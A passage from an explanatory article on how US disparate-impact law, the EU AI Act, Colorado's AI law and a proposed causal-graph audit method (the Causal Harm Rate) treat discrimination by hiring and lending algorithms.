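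The office also wants plaintiffs to meet a "robust causality requirement" by showing that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the disparity. In the hiring model, the employer's use of the test produces the gap in hiring, but schools may have produced the gap in scores. If a court counted the schools as an outside factor, the plaintiff would lose, even with a perfect estimate of the indirect effect.

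The opinion does not bind the courts, and agencies cannot repeal statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The EEOC may soon withdraw its guidelines, since Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to do so has gone to the White House for review.

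Fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending and employment, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court in October. A national lender may therefore have to justify a disparity to a state even though federal regulators no longer ask about one.

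Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that civil rights law sets the right standard for any screening tool, including an AI system, which is that it must measure what the job requires. An employer can study whether a tool meets that standard without a causal graph of race or sex, but the answer determines whether the path through the test score is allowed.

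### European and Colorado rules

The European Union's AI Act treats bias mainly as a data problem. Companies that develop high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring systems, must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act does not define a fair result or list acceptable paths.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets developers process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not do. They must restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer correcting for those does not need this exception. The exception does not settle whether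 an employer that finds bias may then score men and women by different formulas.

Developers do not yet have to comply with these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. Europe's ordinary discrimination laws apply in the meantime. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment also extended the permission to use sensitive data to developers and users of other AI systems.

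Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. It exempted self-testing to find and reduce discrimination, which would have made it safer for companies to look for problems. Lawmakers later moved the law's start date from February to June 2026.

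Title VII, Regulation B, the AI Act and the Colorado law do not require anyone to draw a causal graph or estimate the effect along a path. A company can submit such an analysis as evidence, but it can choose a graph that suits its case.

### Committing to a graph in advance

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose a way to limit that freedom. Before using a model, a bank would publish a causal graph with each path marked as allowed or forbidden. It would then attach a signed record to every decision, linking the decision to that version of the graph. After a complaint, the bank could no longer claim that a path it had marked as forbidden was allowed all along.

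The Causal Harm Rate measures discrimination as the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only. In a test on 10,000 artificial loan applicants, modeled on statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority, the rate was zero when gender affected loans only through allowed variables. Adding a direct penalty for one gender raised it to 43%.

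They then deleted the graph's arrow from gender to the loan decision and repeated the audit of the direct penalty. The rate fell to 1.2%, well below their 5% limit, although the model was still discriminating. A signature proves that a bank has not changed its graph, but not that the graph was right, and a bank has a reason to leave out an arrow that would incriminate it.

Another of their results is hard to explain. They report a rate of 39% when the model penalizes applicants over 55, which they treat as discrimination by proxy. But in their equations gender does not influence age, so changing an applicant's gender should not change whether the penalty applies.

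The proposal would be more convincing if someone other than the bank approved the graph. Two experts drew the study's graph and agreed fairly well on which arrows to include and which to allow, but a regulator or court could still reject their list of allowed paths. The bank would then know that 43% of its decisions depended on a forbidden path, but would still have to find a lawful way to correct them.
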